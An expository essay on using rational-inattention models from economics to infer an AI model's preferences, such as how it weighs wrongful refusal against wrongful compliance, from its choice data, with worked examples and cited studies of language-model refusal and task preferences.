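# Inferring an AI system's preferences from its choices with rational-inattention models

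## What it would mean to infer an AI system's preferences from its choices

Rational-inattention models are economic models of choice under limited attention. A chooser starts with some idea of its situation, spends effort to learn more, and then takes whichever option looks best. Because learning takes effort, the chooser usually stops short of certainty, so it makes mistakes, and its choices look partly random over many similar cases. Economists developed these models to explain the behaviour of people and firms. An AI system's outputs also vary from case to case, and its evaluators often want to know what it values but can observe only what it does. Economists call inferring values from choices "revealed preference". Rational inattention makes this inference harder because a choice reflects both what the chooser wants and what it has learned.

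### The same refusal rates from different systems

Suppose an evaluator tests a language model on a large set of requests, half harmful and half benign, and the model can either refuse or comply. It wrongly complies with 20% of the harmful requests and wrongly refuses 30% of the benign ones. Does it treat wrongful compliance as the worse mistake?

The lower error rate on harmful requests is weak evidence that wrongful compliance is a worse mistake than wrongful refusal under the system's preferences, and the stake ratio helps show why the evidence is weak. This ratio is the value gained by refusing a harmful request rather than complying with it, divided by the value gained by complying with a benign request rather than refusing it. If the ratio is above 1, wrongful compliance is the worse mistake.

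Suppose a system has a stake ratio of 3, and its only information about a request comes from a crude detector that flags 80% of harmful requests and 30% of benign ones. The system refuses flagged requests. An unflagged request still has a 22% chance of being harmful, but the system complies because three times that chance (3 × 0.22 = 0.66) is less than the 0.78 chance that the request is benign.

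Another system might have a stake ratio of 1 and a better detector. Its detector has a loud alarm that sounds for 80% of harmful requests and 30% of benign ones, as before, and a faint alarm that sounds for another 15% of harmful requests and 20% of benign ones. After a faint alarm, the chance of harm is 43%. Because the stakes are equal, the system refuses only when harm is more likely than not, so it complies after a faint alarm. It therefore refuses 80% of harmful requests and 30% of benign ones, just as the previous system does.

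Both systems complied with a fifth of the harmful requests. The crude detector missed all of these. The better detector gave a weak warning for three quarters of them, but its system complied anyway because its concern about harm was mild. With a stake ratio of 3, that system would have refused 95% of the harmful requests and 50% of the benign ones. An evaluator who sees only that a system refuses 80% of harmful requests and 30% of benign ones cannot tell whether it detects harm poorly or has only mild concern about it.

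Caplin (2016), in *Measuring and Modeling Attention*, traces this ambiguity to a 1960 paper by Block and Marschak on people who do not always choose the same one of two objects. Such a person may have trouble perceiving what the objects are like, or may perceive them perfectly well and find them almost equally desirable. Block and Marschak called the two causes "perceptibility" and "desirability", and thought that prediction could depend on separating them, because a change in circumstances may alter only one.

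Random utility models explain choices entirely by desirability. The chooser knows its options, and its choices vary because utility contains a random term. Buchanan and Foster (2026) show in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* that the rule by which a language model samples its next word has exactly this form, if one reads the model's internal scores for the possible words as utilities and the sampling noise as the random term. If every harmful request in the refusal test had the same 80% chance of refusal and every benign one the same 30%, their reading would give a stake ratio of ln(0.8/0.2) ÷ ln(0.7/0.3), or about 1.6. The same two percentages are therefore compatible with stake ratios of 3, 1 and 1.6, depending on what one assumes about detection.

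Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, ran a test like this one on 13 real language models. They varied the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a user's message) and split refusal behaviour into two parts using signal detection theory, a method psychologists use to study perception. If H is the refusal rate on unsafe requests, F is the rate on safe ones, and z is the function that converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, then d′ = z(H) − z(F) measures how well refusals separate unsafe requests from safe ones, and c = −½[z(H) + z(F)] measures reluctance to refuse. d′ averaged 2.46 under prompts that asked for direct answers, and c ranged from 0.30 under prompts that asked for refusals to 0.55 under the direct-answer prompts. The imaginary model in the running example has a d′ of 1.37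 and a c of −0.16, so it is worse than the typical real model at telling unsafe requests from safe ones, and quicker to refuse. All 13 models refused more readily under the refusal prompts than under the direct-answer prompts, while the effects on d′ were smaller and differed in direction from model to model. Most of the evidence comes from the ten open-weight models, which faced 850 requests each, because the three frontier models faced only 28 to 30.

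In this model, c depends on what a system expects as well as on its values. A system that expects most requests to be harmful will refuse readily even if it treats both mistakes as equally bad. Detection, measured by d′, may also depend on values, because a chooser with more at stake has more reason to look closely. Rational-inattention models allow for this by letting the chooser select the quality of its evidence, which signal detection theory takes as given.

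### States, beliefs and utilities

The state, s, is the fact that determines which output is best. In the refusal test, it is whether the request is harmful. The prior, μ, is the set of probabilities the chooser assigns to the states before processing the case. If the model's prior matches the test, μ(harmful) is 0.5, though a model trained mostly on innocent requests might well start lower. Processing the request produces a signal, which is anything inside the system that varies with the state, like the alarms above. Bayes' rule combines the prior and the signal into a posterior, γ, the chooser's probabilities after processing. The utility u(a,s) is the value of output a in state s, so the refusal test involves four utilities.

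The attention cost represents, in units of utility, whatever limits how much the chooser learns. For a person, that might be time or effort. A language model may not give anything up to learn more, in which case the term represents a limit such as a fixed amount of computation per word.

Matějka and McKay (2015), in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, set the problem out in two stages. The chooser first decides how its signals will depend on the state, with more informative signals costing more. It then receives a signal, forms a posterior and takes the output with the highest expected utility. If Q(γ) is the probability of ending up at posterior γ, the chooser picks Q to maximise

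Σ_γ Q(γ) · max_a Σ_s γ(s)u(a,s) − cost of Q,

subject to the condition that the posteriors average out to the prior. Much then depends on the form of the cost, which the formula leaves open.

An evaluator observes only state-dependent choice data, meaning the frequency P(a|s) of each output a in each state s, and not the model's signals or posteriors. These data are richer than the choice frequencies economists ordinarily use. An evaluator who knew only that the model refuses 55% of all requests could infer very little about how well it detects harmful requests or what it values. To split that figure by state, the evaluator has to know the state even when the model doesn't. *Rationally Inattentive Behavior* (Caplin, Dean and Leahy, 2017) gives the example of shoppers who are unsure whether a posted price includes sales tax, when the researcher knows whether it does. In a refusal test, the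 evaluator takes the state from the labels on the requests. If training taught the model to draw the line between harmful and benign differently from the labeller, some of its apparent mistakes will only be disagreements about where that line falls.

One can use state-dependent data to compute a revealed posterior for each output, μ(s)P(a|s)/P(a), which is the probability of each state given that the model produced that output.

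| Output | Rate when harmful | Rate when benign | Overall rate | Revealed probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 80% | 30% | 55% | 0.727 |
| Comply | 20% | 70% | 45% | 0.222 |

A refusal implies a 0.727 probability that the request is harmful (0.40 ÷ 0.55), and compliance implies 0.222 (0.10 ÷ 0.45). The average of these two probabilities, weighted by how often each output occurs, equals the prior of 0.5, as Bayes' rule requires.

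Caplin and Dean (2013) point out in *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Processing* that these numbers are the beliefs on which the system acted if it takes each output at only one posterior, and that otherwise they are averages. For the crude detector, 0.222 is the actual posterior after silence. For the better detector, it is a weighted average of 0.43 after a faint alarm and 0.09 after silence. Matějka and McKay's theory rules out such averaging, because an optimal chooser would not use attention to tell two signals apart and then act the same way on both. That argument is sound for a chooser that economises on information, but a trained network may carry many distinctions that don't affect whether it refuses. The one-posterior-per-output assumption therefore needs its own evidence for AI systems.

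The last term, identification, means that only one value of an unknown quantity is compatible with the data, up to stated normalisations. Some normalisations are harmless because they change no choices, such as adding the same amount to the utility of both outputs when a request is harmful, or multiplying every utility and the attention cost by ten. Neither operation changes the stake ratio, so it is a sensible target for the evaluator. But if the attention cost is also unknown, a range of stake ratios will fit the choice data, so identifying the ratio requires outside information.

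### An economic theory built for the opposite problem

Rational inattention began in macroeconomics. In *Implications of rational inattention*, Sims (2003) proposed that actions can depend on observations only through a communication channel of finite capacity, as defined in Claude Shannon's information theory. He showed that this limit could play much the same role as adjustment costs in standard control models. Dean (2022) notes in *Rational Inattention Lecture 2* that the limit was a hard one, and Caplin credits Woodford (2009) with the now usual approach of giving information a cost instead. The early applications mostly concerned continuous choices, such as how much to save. As late as 2006, Sims observed in *Rational Inattention* that the literature had considered only Gaussian (bell-curve) uncertainty.

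Refusing or complying is a choice from a short list of options, and the theory for such choices came later. Engh (2026) dates a tractable version to about a decade ago and credits it to Matějka and McKay and to Caplin, Dean and Leahy. Matějka and McKay found that when Shannon's measure of information is used as the cost, optimal choices follow the logit formula familiar from applied economics, adjusted to favour options that looked good beforehand.

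Caplin and Dean asked, more generally, what choices can reveal if the researcher assumes nothing about the form of the information cost. Their published article, *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition* (2015), examines how far choice data can be used to recover that cost when utilities are known. Their 2013 draft assumes that the researcher knows both the chooser's utility function and its prior. Caplin and colleagues also start from known utilities and recover the cost.

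That suits a laboratory, where the experimenter decides what each answer pays. An evaluator of an AI system wants to learn the utilities, and has no independent measurement of the cost of attention. Caplin and Dean mention a way around this, which is to offer the chooser gambles whose payoffs do not depend on the state, so that there is nothing to learn and only utility can drive the choice. In the refusal test, the model would choose between explicit gambles, such as a sure wrongful refusal and some chance of a wrongful compliance. The evaluator would then have to make the strong assumption that the model's answers to such odd questions reflect the same utilities as its handling of real requests.

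Researchers usually take utility as known, but Kristensen and Zhu (2026), in *Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models*, treat payoffs, priors and the unit cost of information all as unknown. Their model still uses Shannon's measure as the form of the cost. They show that enough observed variation in the circumstances of choice can identify the systematic parts of all three unknowns. They also show that researchers learn very little if they know little about the model's structure and do not restrict which circumstances affect which unknown. In their view there is "precious little theoretical work" on the econometrics of these models.

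### Three things "true preferences" could mean

Even if the evaluator arrived at a stake ratio, it would be unclear what the ratio described. People who speak of an AI system's true preferences may mean a utility function that fits its choices, the objective its developers used in training, or an internal representation that causes its outputs, and these can differ.

Choice data are direct evidence about only one item in that list, the fitted utility function. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) use the word "preferences" in this sense in *AI Revealed Preferences*, defining them as dispositions to choose one thing over another, so they can set aside whether models are conscious. They gave 20 models pairs of tasks, had each model carry out the task it picked (cutting the longest outputs short), and fitted a score to each task so that differences in score predicted the choices. The models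 favoured the shorter version of a task more often when it was tedious, such as sorting a list alphabetically, than when it was creative. More capable models also had stronger and more consistent preferences. Block and Marschak's distinction matters for that last result because scoring tasks this way means treating any variation left after accounting for the order of the options as a difference in value. A model that only got better at telling tasks apart could therefore also appear to have developed stronger preferences.

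The training objective is a fact about what developers did, so their own records are the best evidence for it. A model's choices can only show whether training had the intended effect. In one controlled case, Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned an open model towards preset attitudes to financial risk, and its choices matched the targets very closely. Ordinary training is much less controlled. Wang and colleagues argue that many of the preferences they measured have no obvious source in training objectives, and note that developers often reward models for doing the tedious tasks that the models tend to avoid. A developer who penalised wrongful compliance three times as heavily as wrongful refusal therefore could not assume that the finished model has a stake ratio of 3.

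To find an internal cause of a model's choices, researchers have to examine its internals. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) used choices to fit a utility score to each of 6,000 tasks, then looked for a direction in the model's internal activity that predicted the scores. They found one in each of two open models. In Gemma-3-27B, they also added the direction to the model's processing of one task in a pair and subtracted it from the other. As they went from a strong push against a task to a strong push in its favour, the chance that the model chose it rose from about 1% to about 99%, while a random direction of the same size had no effect. They used the choice data to find the direction, but needed the intervention to show that it affected choices. The ranking of tasks also changed with the persona. The direction rated benign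 tasks above harmful ones under the default assistant persona, and the order reversed when a prompt told the model to play an evil character.

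## Posterior-separable attention costs and the choices they predict

Any stake ratio fitted to a system's choices depends on what the evaluator assumes about the cost of attention. Most economists assume this cost is posterior-separable, an assumption that *Posterior Separable Cost of Information* (Denti, 2022) calls "nearly universal" in work on rational inattention. The assumption makes a chooser's behaviour easy to calculate, but it rules out some behaviour that is common in practice.

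### A price for each belief

Under a posterior-separable cost, every posterior γ has a price K(γ), and the attention cost is the average price of the posteriors the chooser reaches. With this average in place of the unspecified cost, the chooser now picks the probabilities Q(γ) to maximise

Σ_γ Q(γ) · [max_a Σ_s γ(s)u(a,s) − K(γ)], subject to Σ_γ Q(γ)γ = μ.

K is convex and equals zero at the prior, so learning nothing has zero attention cost, and the cost rises as beliefs move further from the prior. In the refusal test, a posterior is a single number, p, the probability that the request is harmful. If the system acts on its revealed posteriors of 0.727 and 0.222, its attention cost is 0.55K(0.727) + 0.45K(0.222).

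In *Rationally Inattentive Behavior*, Caplin and colleagues let K vary in any way with the prior. They call a cost uniformly posterior-separable if the same convex function T applies at every prior, so that the cost is the average of T(γ) minus T(μ). The distinction matters only when the prior changes, as it does when an evaluator compares test sets with different shares of harmful requests.

Three cost functions come up often. The Shannon cost is proportional to the expected fall in entropy. The quadratic cost is proportional to the expected fall in variance, as Mensch and Malik (2024) explain in *Posterior-Mean Separable Costs of Information Acquisition*. The log-likelihood-ratio cost, due to Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz, depends on how differently signals are distributed in different states. De Oliveira and Mensch (2026), in *Posterior-Separable Costs and Menu Preferences*, list it among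 the commonly used posterior-separable costs. The table gives each function for two states and the cost it assigns to the crude detector in the refusal test. The log-likelihood-ratio cost is shown in a version that treats the two states alike. The constants κ, k and β set the scale.

| Cost | K(p) | Detector's cost when 50% of requests are harmful | Detector's cost when 1% are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
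| Shannon | κ[p ln p + (1−p) ln(1−p)], less its value at μ | 0.13κ | 0.005κ |
| Quadratic | k(p−μ)² | 0.06k | 0.0001k |
| Log-likelihood ratio | β[p/μ − (1−p)/(1−μ)] · [ln(p/(1−p)) − ln(μ/(1−μ))] | 1.12β | 1.12β |

The Shannon and quadratic costs are uniformly posterior-separable. Both assign a far lower cost to the same detector when harmful requests are rare, because its flags then move beliefs very little. The log-likelihood-ratio cost of a detector is the same whatever the prior, which requires K to change with the prior.

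Economists disagree about which is more sensible. Bloedel and Zhong (2020) study a chooser who can gather information in steps and minimizes the cost of doing so. They show that the resulting cost must depend on the prior, and they partially justify uniformly posterior-separable costs. Denti, Marinacci and Rustichini (2022), in *Experimental Cost of Information*, start from a cost attached to the experiment, meaning the rule by which signals depend on the state, and find that many posterior-based costs are inconsistent with any such cost. A trained network runs much the same computation on a request however common harmful requests are, which looks more like a cost attached to the experiment than one attached to beliefs.

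### The tangent-line solution

Suppose correctly refusing a harmful request is worth 1.19, correctly complying with a benign one is worth 1.05, and both mistakes are worth zero, so the stake ratio is about 1.13. Suppose also that half the requests are harmful and attention has a Shannon cost with κ = 1.

The problem can be solved on a graph with p running from 0 to 1 along the horizontal axis. The expected utility of refusing is the rising line 1.19p, and the expected utility of complying is the falling line 1.05(1−p). Subtracting K(p) from each gives two humped curves, which Caplin and colleagues call net utilities. If a chooser splits its cases between two posteriors, its average net utility is the height, at the prior, of the straight line joining the two corresponding points on the curves. The chooser does best with the line that is highest at the prior, which rests on top of both curves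 and touches each once.

In the example, the line touches the refusal curve at p = 0.727 and the compliance curve at p = 0.222. These posteriors average to 0.5 only if the system refuses 55% of the time, and Bayes' rule then gives refusal rates of 80% for harmful requests and 30% for benign ones. The system's outputs give it an expected utility of 0.84, and subtracting the attention cost of 0.13 leaves 0.71. Refusing every request without examining it would give about 0.6. Perfect detection would give 1.12 with an attention cost of 0.69, leaving 0.43, so a system with these preferences would still make these mistakes even if it were able to avoid them all.

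With a uniformly posterior-separable cost, changing the prior shifts the curves in the same picture up or down together without changing their shape, so the line touches them at the same two points. If only 30% of requests are harmful, the system still acts on beliefs of 0.727 and 0.222, but it reaches the higher one less often, and it refuses 37% of harmful requests and 6% of benign ones. If the prior is below 22.2%, it lies outside the two touching points, so the system gathers no information about requests and complies with all of them.

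The shape of K determines how choices respond to incentives. At the original stakes, a quadratic cost with k = 2.21 predicts that the chooser refuses 81% of harmful requests and 31% of benign ones. This is almost the same as the Shannon prediction, so an evaluator who saw only choices at these stakes could hardly tell the two costs apart. If every payoff doubles, the Shannon chooser refuses 92% of harmful requests and 12% of benign ones, while the quadratic chooser refuses every harmful request and only 3% of benign ones. The quadratic chooser can reach certainty because the slope of its cost stays finite, whereas the slope of the Shannon cost grows without limit as p approaches 0 or 1.

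### The Shannon choice rule

For the Shannon cost, the tangent line leads to an explicit formula. Draw the tangent to output a's net-utility curve at its posterior γ_a and extend it to the edge of the graph where state s is certain. Its height there is u(a,s) − κ ln γ_a(s), plus a constant that is the same for all outputs. Outputs that share a tangent line must agree on this height in each state, so γ_a(s) = h(s) · exp(u(a,s)/κ) for every output in use, where h(s) does not depend on the output. By Bayes' rule μ(s)P(a|s) = P(a)γ_a(s). Substituting for γ_a(s), and using the fact that the output probabilities in each state add up to one, gives

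P(a|s) = P(a) exp(u(a,s)/κ) ÷ Σ_b P(b) exp(u(b,s)/κ).

This is the adjusted logit formula that Matějka and McKay found. It differs from an ordinary logit by weighting each output by P(a), its overall frequency. Given those weights, the relative frequency of two outputs in a state depends only on the difference between their utilities in that state.

P(a) looks like a fixed bias towards certain outputs, but the chooser selects it along with everything else. The Shannon cost equals κ times the average divergence between what the system does in each state and what it does overall, so a system saves on attention by having a default and departing from it only when the gain is large enough. Caplin, Dean and Leahy (2018), in *Rational Inattention, Optimal Consideration Sets and Stochastic Choice*, substitute the formula back into the chooser's problem and show that only the overall frequencies remain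 to be found. They maximise

κ Σ_s μ(s) ln[Σ_b P(b) exp(u(b,s)/κ)].

The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm finds the answer. It starts from a guess at P(a), computes the choice rule, averages the result over states to get a new P(a), and repeats. In the refusal test, starting from an even split between refusing and complying gives refusal rates of 77% and 26% in the two states after the first round, which average to 51%. Further rounds settle at an overall refusal rate of 55%, with 80% in the first state and 30% in the second.

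For some outputs the procedure drives P(a) to zero. Caplin and colleagues prove that a set of frequencies is optimal exactly when

Σ_s μ(s) exp(u(a,s)/κ) ÷ Σ_b P(b) exp(u(b,s)/κ) ≤ 1

for every available output, with equality for those in use. Suppose the system could also ask the user to clarify, and that asking were worth 0.65 whether or not the request was harmful. That beats refusing blindly or complying blindly. But the left-hand side comes to 0.95, so the system never asks, because it does better still by looking at the request and then refusing or complying.

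An output's absence is therefore weak evidence that the system dislikes it. How often an output is used also need not rise or fall steadily with the cost of attention. In an example from Caplin and colleagues, a shopper choosing between one safe product and several risky ones buys the safe product only when the cost of attention is very high, because it spares the shopper from having to learn, or very low, because the shopper can then discover that all the risky products are bad.

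### Conditions that choices must satisfy

These predictions rest on a particular K, but an evaluator can also ask whether any K would fit a system's choices. For a fixed prior, Denti gives two conditions. The first, called NIAS, is that each output must be the best one at its revealed posterior. The second, which Mensch and Malik call "no improving posterior cycles", is that no reallocation of individual posteriors between decision problems may raise total utility. This second condition is stricter than NIAC, which only rules out gains from swapping whole distributions of posteriors.

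For example, suppose a system has revealed posteriors of 0.727 and 0.222 in the refusal test, but 0.6 and 0.4 in a version with doubled stakes. We could swap some of the 0.6 posteriors in the doubled-stakes version for a mixture of 0.727 and 0.222 from the original test with the same average. Each test's posteriors would still average to its prior, and the total attention cost would not change, because each posterior has the same cost in both tests. But total utility would rise, because the sharper posteriors would be used where good decisions are worth twice as much, so no posterior-separable cost can explain the system's choices.

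For a finite set of decision problems, Denti reduces the check to a linear program, a standard optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. Denti also gives an index of how badly a dataset violates the condition, which is useful because a strict test can fail on a single small deviation.

Caplin and colleagues instead characterise the class by which changes to a problem should leave behaviour unchanged. Under their main axiom for posterior-separable costs, one output can be replaced by another without changing behaviour towards the remaining outputs. Uniformly posterior-separable costs also satisfy "locally invariant posteriors", the property that kept the posteriors at 0.727 and 0.222 when the prior fell to 30%. The Shannon cost is the only uniformly posterior-separable cost that also satisfies "invariance under compression", which requires that merging states with identical payoffs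 does not change behaviour. If disguised and blatant harmful requests have the same payoffs, a Shannon chooser must therefore refuse both at the same rate. An evaluator can test this by comparing refusal rates for the two kinds of request.

De Oliveira and Mensch instead use the chooser's preferences between menus of options before it has learned anything. They add two axioms to an existing theory of such preferences. Under Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives, if two groups of options each add no value to a menu, adding both groups together also adds no value. Under Ignorance Equivalence, for each menu there is a single option that requires no learning, is worth exactly as much as the menu, and adds no value when added to the menu. In the refusal test, this option would be an output worth 0.81 when the request is harmful and 0.61 when it is benign, the heights of the tangent line at the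 two edges of the graph.

They prove that the two axioms hold exactly when the cost is posterior-separable and smooth enough for every menu to have only one such tangent line (or plane, with more states). Their counterexample is K(p) = |p−0.5| + (p−0.5)², which has a kink at the prior, so even a little learning has a substantial cost. Adding either of two options to a safe one is useless, but adding both makes it worthwhile to learn the state fully and raises the menu's value. Posterior separability alone therefore does not guarantee the first axiom. Applying these axioms also requires knowing which menus a system would rather face, and ordinary refusal data do not contain that information.

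### Evidence from people

Most of the experimental evidence comes from people. In *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, Dean and Neligh (2023) found that people adjusted their attention when incentives changed, as rational inattention predicts. In an earlier draft, Dean and Neligh (2017) note that this contradicts random utility models and other models with fixed attention. But the published results are inconsistent with Shannon costs in two ways.

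Bloedel, Denti and Pomatto (2025) report in *Modeling information acquisition via f-divergence and duality* that people in perceptual experiments tend to respond less to incentives than a Shannon cost predicts. Suppose a participant guesses which of two equally likely states is true and earns a reward only for a correct guess. Under a Shannon cost, the log-odds of a correct answer are proportional to the reward, so someone who is right 60% of the time should be right 69% of the time when the reward doubles and 84% when it quadruples.

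Some states are also harder to tell apart than others. If a participant has to say whether most of the dots on a screen are red, every screen with a red majority has the same payoffs. Invariance under compression then implies that people do as well with 51 red dots out of 100 as with 90. Dean and Neligh's data best fit a generalisation of the Shannon model that allows for differences in difficulty and for a more flexible response to incentives.

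Both findings count against the Shannon cost but not against the wider posterior-separable class. A posterior-separable K can assign a high cost to distinguishing similar states. In the guessing task, if K is symmetric between the two states, the chooser learns until K′(p) equals the reward, so a suitable K will match any accuracy that rises steadily with the reward. The 2017 draft reports more support for posterior-separable costs than for Shannon's, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because such a flexible class was likely to fit better.

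Uniform posterior separability is more demanding. Denti shows that it can imply implausible behaviour in a version of the dots task where both the stakes and the prior change. Suppose a participant chooses to learn the state perfectly when red and blue majorities are equally likely. If the stakes then rise slightly and a red majority becomes almost certain, under this assumption the participant must still learn the state perfectly, however small the remaining doubt. One of Dean and Neligh's experiments varied the prior, but Denti points out that it cannot test the stricter assumption because the available options and their payoffs stayed the same throughout.

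All posterior-separable costs have trouble with inconclusive evidence. A medical test may come back positive, negative or inconclusive, but Bloedel and colleagues, citing Denti, say that these costs can produce such a mixture only in knife-edge cases. In the clarifying-question example, the system never asks if asking is worth 0.70. At 0.71 it asks about five times in six, refuses the rest of the time and never complies. All three outputs occur together only at one exact value in between, where three curves touch the same line. A real system that sometimes refuses, sometimes complies and sometimes asks would therefore be hard to explain with two states and a posterior-separable cost. The evaluator could add states, each of which allows another output, or give up posterior separability.

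### A wider class: f-information

Bloedel and colleagues take the second route. They start from the fact that a system has learned something only if it behaves differently in different states, and they measure the cost by how far its behaviour in each state lies from a common reference distribution α. If f is a convex function that is never negative and equals zero when all its arguments are 1, the f-information cost is

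min over α of Σ_a α(a) · f(P(a|s₁)/α(a), …, P(a|s_n)/α(a)).

The minimisation picks the reference distribution closest to the system's behaviour. With the Shannon choice of f, the closest reference is the overall frequency of each output, 55% refusal and 45% compliance in the running example, and the cost is again 0.13κ. Every posterior-separable cost is an f-information cost for which the reference equals the overall frequencies. With other choices of f, the closest reference differs from the overall frequencies. For example, if f averages the squared differences between each ratio and 1, the closest reference has 54% refusals rather than 55%.

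The optimal choices have the same structure as the Shannon rule:

P(a|s) = α(a) · g_s(a),

where g_s(a) replaces the exponential. It is the derivative, with respect to state s, of a function computed from f (its convex conjugate), evaluated at the utilities of output a weighted by the prior and adjusted so that the probabilities in each state add up to one. Unlike the exponential, g_s(a) can depend on an output's utility in every state, and through the adjustment on which other outputs are available. A change in how much a system minds refusing benign requests could then alter the relative frequency of its outputs on harmful ones, even after allowing for their overall frequencies.

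Much of the paper concerns Csiszár information, the case in which f adds up one identical term per state, weighted by the prior. It overlaps with the posterior-separable class only at the Shannon cost. Bloedel and colleagues show that it can accommodate inconclusive evidence and a much wider range of responses to incentives. They interpret α(a) as the salience of an output, so an output may be frequent partly because it is salient, not only because it is valuable. They leave a full account of which choice data are consistent with f-information for future work, so evaluators do not yet have a general test for f-information like Denti's test for posterior-separable costs.

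## What choices reveal when values and attention costs are both unknown

Denti's test assumes that a chooser's utilities are known and checks whether some posterior-separable cost fits its choices. An evaluator of an AI system knows neither the utilities nor the cost. Refusal rates of 80% and 30% still rule out some stake ratios, but the remaining range is wide, and assuming a posterior-separable cost does not narrow it.

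### What the refusal rates rule out

The least demanding condition on choices is NIAS, or "no improving action switches". For every output a that a system uses, and every other output b available to it,

Σ_s μ(s)P(a|s)u(a,s) ≥ Σ_s μ(s)P(a|s)u(b,s).

Dividing both sides by P(a) turns the weights into a's revealed posterior, so the inequality means that a is at least as good as b at that posterior.

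Any system that acts sensibly on its beliefs satisfies NIAS. Each time it produces a, the expected utility of a is at least as high as that of b at the posterior it then holds. Averaging over every case where it produces a gives the formula above. The average can cover any number of posteriors, so NIAS holds even for a network that represents many distinctions its outputs don't reflect. It also holds for a system that directs its attention badly. Caplin and Dean credit Caplin and Martin with showing that NIAS characterises Bayesian behaviour whether or not attention is rational.

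In the refusal test, write the stake ratio as g_H/g_B, where g_H is the gain from refusing a harmful request and g_B the gain from complying with a benign one. Half the requests are harmful, so the prior cancels and NIAS becomes

0.8g_H ≥ 0.3g_B and 0.7g_B ≥ 0.2g_H.

The stake ratio is at least 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 by the first inequality and at most 0.7/0.2 = 3.5 by the second. This range includes the earlier ratios of 3, 1 and 1.6 for these refusal rates. It doesn't answer the evaluator's original question, because wrongful compliance could still be the worse mistake, the lesser one, or equally bad.

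The choices of a more accurate system reveal less about its values. If a system refused 95% of harmful requests and 5% of benign ones, its stake ratio could be anywhere from about 0.05 to 19, because a system that nearly always recognises harm will refuse harmful requests and comply with benign ones at almost any stakes. Gupta and Tanwisuth's average figures for real models under direct-answer prompts correspond to refusing about 75% of unsafe requests and 4% of safe ones. With equal numbers of each, a model with those rates could have any stake ratio from 0.05 to 3.9.

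These ranges also assume that the system's prior matches the frequencies in the test. If the system in the running example expected only one request in ten to be harmful, both ends of its range would be nine times as high, at about 3.4 and 31.5.

### Comparing choices across decision problems

NIAS applies to each decision problem separately. NIAC, or "no improving attention cycles", compares several. Let G(A,π) be the highest expected utility that a chooser can get in problem A with information π. For problems A₁ to A_J with the same prior, let π_j be the information revealed by the choices in A_j, meaning the revealed posteriors and their frequencies. NIAC requires, for every such list of problems,

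Σ_j G(A_j, π_j) ≥ Σ_j G(A_j, π_{j+1}), where π_{J+1} is π₁.

Passing each problem's information along to the one before it therefore cannot raise total utility.

In each problem, the information an optimal chooser actually used must have been worth at least as much, after subtracting its cost, as the information it used in the next problem would have been. Adding these inequalities around the cycle cancels the costs, because each appears once on each side, and leaves only expected utilities. The evaluator sees only the revealed information, which may be coarser than the information the system used. Substituting the revealed information leaves the left-hand side unchanged, because that side is the expected utility of the choices the system made. The substitution cannot raise the right-hand side, because coarser information is never more useful, so the inequality still holds.

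In an example from Caplin and Dean, two states are equally likely. In one problem the right answer pays 10 in the first state and 20 in the second, and in another it pays 10 in both. A chooser gets the right answer two thirds of the time in the first problem and three quarters of the time in the second, so it is more accurate when less is at stake. Its expected utilities in the two problems add up to 17.5. Swapping the information between the problems would raise the total to about 17.9, so no single attention cost can explain both sets of choices.

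The main theorem of *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition* is that, if the researcher knows the utilities and the prior, some attention cost explains the data exactly when NIAS and NIAC both hold. The proof treats the revealed information structures as goods to assign to decision problems, one each. NIAC implies that the observed assignment has the highest possible total utility. By a result of Koopmans and Beckmann, one can then price the goods so that each problem's owner, buying separately, would choose the good already assigned to that problem. These prices serve as the attention costs, and any information structure that never appears in the data gets an infinite cost. NIAS ensures that the chooser uses its information well.

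The theorem establishes only that a suitable cost exists. Caplin and Dean show that if any suitable cost exists, there is also one with three properties: more information never costs less, randomising between two ways of learning costs no more than their average, and learning nothing is free. Choice data therefore cannot refute any of these properties. Their 2013 draft also extends the theorem to choosers that learn in steps and decide after each step whether to continue, which is closer to how a language model reasons before it answers. The conditions stay the same, so the data cannot show whether learning took one step or many.

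With only one decision problem, NIAC rules nothing out, because the only cycle runs from the problem back to itself and the inequality becomes G(A₁,π₁) ≥ G(A₁,π₁). It also rules nothing out if every problem may have its own attention cost, because the costs no longer cancel around the cycle. One can then explain any information the chooser used by assuming that it had zero cost in that problem and that all other information had a prohibitively high cost. An evaluator who runs the refusal test under ten system prompts therefore learns nothing from NIAC without some reason to think that the cost is the same under all ten, and there is evidence that it can vary with the prompt.

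*Unifying Revealed Preference and Revealed Rational Inattention* (2021) covers an intermediate case, in which all problems share one measure of the cost of information but each may have its own limit on that cost. This might describe a model with a longer reasoning budget in some tests than in others. The resulting condition is weaker than NIAC, and the careless-then-careful chooser above satisfies it. Swapping the chooser's information between the two problems would gain 1.25 in the first and lose 0.83 in the second, so a looser limit in the second problem explains why it was more accurate there.

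### Why a posterior-separable cost does not narrow the range

In a single refusal test, then, an unrestricted attention cost adds no conditions to NIAS. The tangent-line solution shows that a posterior-separable cost adds none either, even though it ties the chooser's behaviour to the shape of one convex function K.

Write p_R for the posterior revealed by refusing (0.727) and p_C for the posterior revealed by complying (0.222), and suppose K is smooth. The tangent line touches the two net-utility curves at these posteriors. Extend the tangent for an output a to the edge of the graph where the request is certainly benign, and its height there is

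u(a,benign) − K(p_a) + p_aK′(p_a).

At the edge where the request is certainly harmful, its height is

u(a,harmful) − K(p_a) − (1−p_a)K′(p_a).

Both outputs share the line, so they must agree on each height. Setting the heights equal at the benign edge gives

g_B = [p_RK′(p_R) − K(p_R)] − [p_CK′(p_C) − K(p_C)].

The derivative of xK′(x) − K(x) is xK″(x), so the right-hand side is the integral of xK″(x) from p_C to p_R. The same steps at the harmful edge make g_H the integral of (1−x)K″(x). The stake ratio is therefore

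g_H/g_B = ∫(1−x)K″(x)dx ÷ ∫xK″(x)dx, with both integrals running from p_C to p_R.

Let m be the average of x between 0.222 and 0.727, weighted by K″(x), the curvature of the cost function. Then m is the system's break-even belief, the probability of harm at which refusing and complying are equally good, and the stake ratio is (1−m)/m. Moving the curvature of K towards one end of the interval or the other can put m anywhere between 0.222 and 0.727, and so the stake ratio anywhere between 3.5 and 0.375, which are the same limits already obtained from NIAS.

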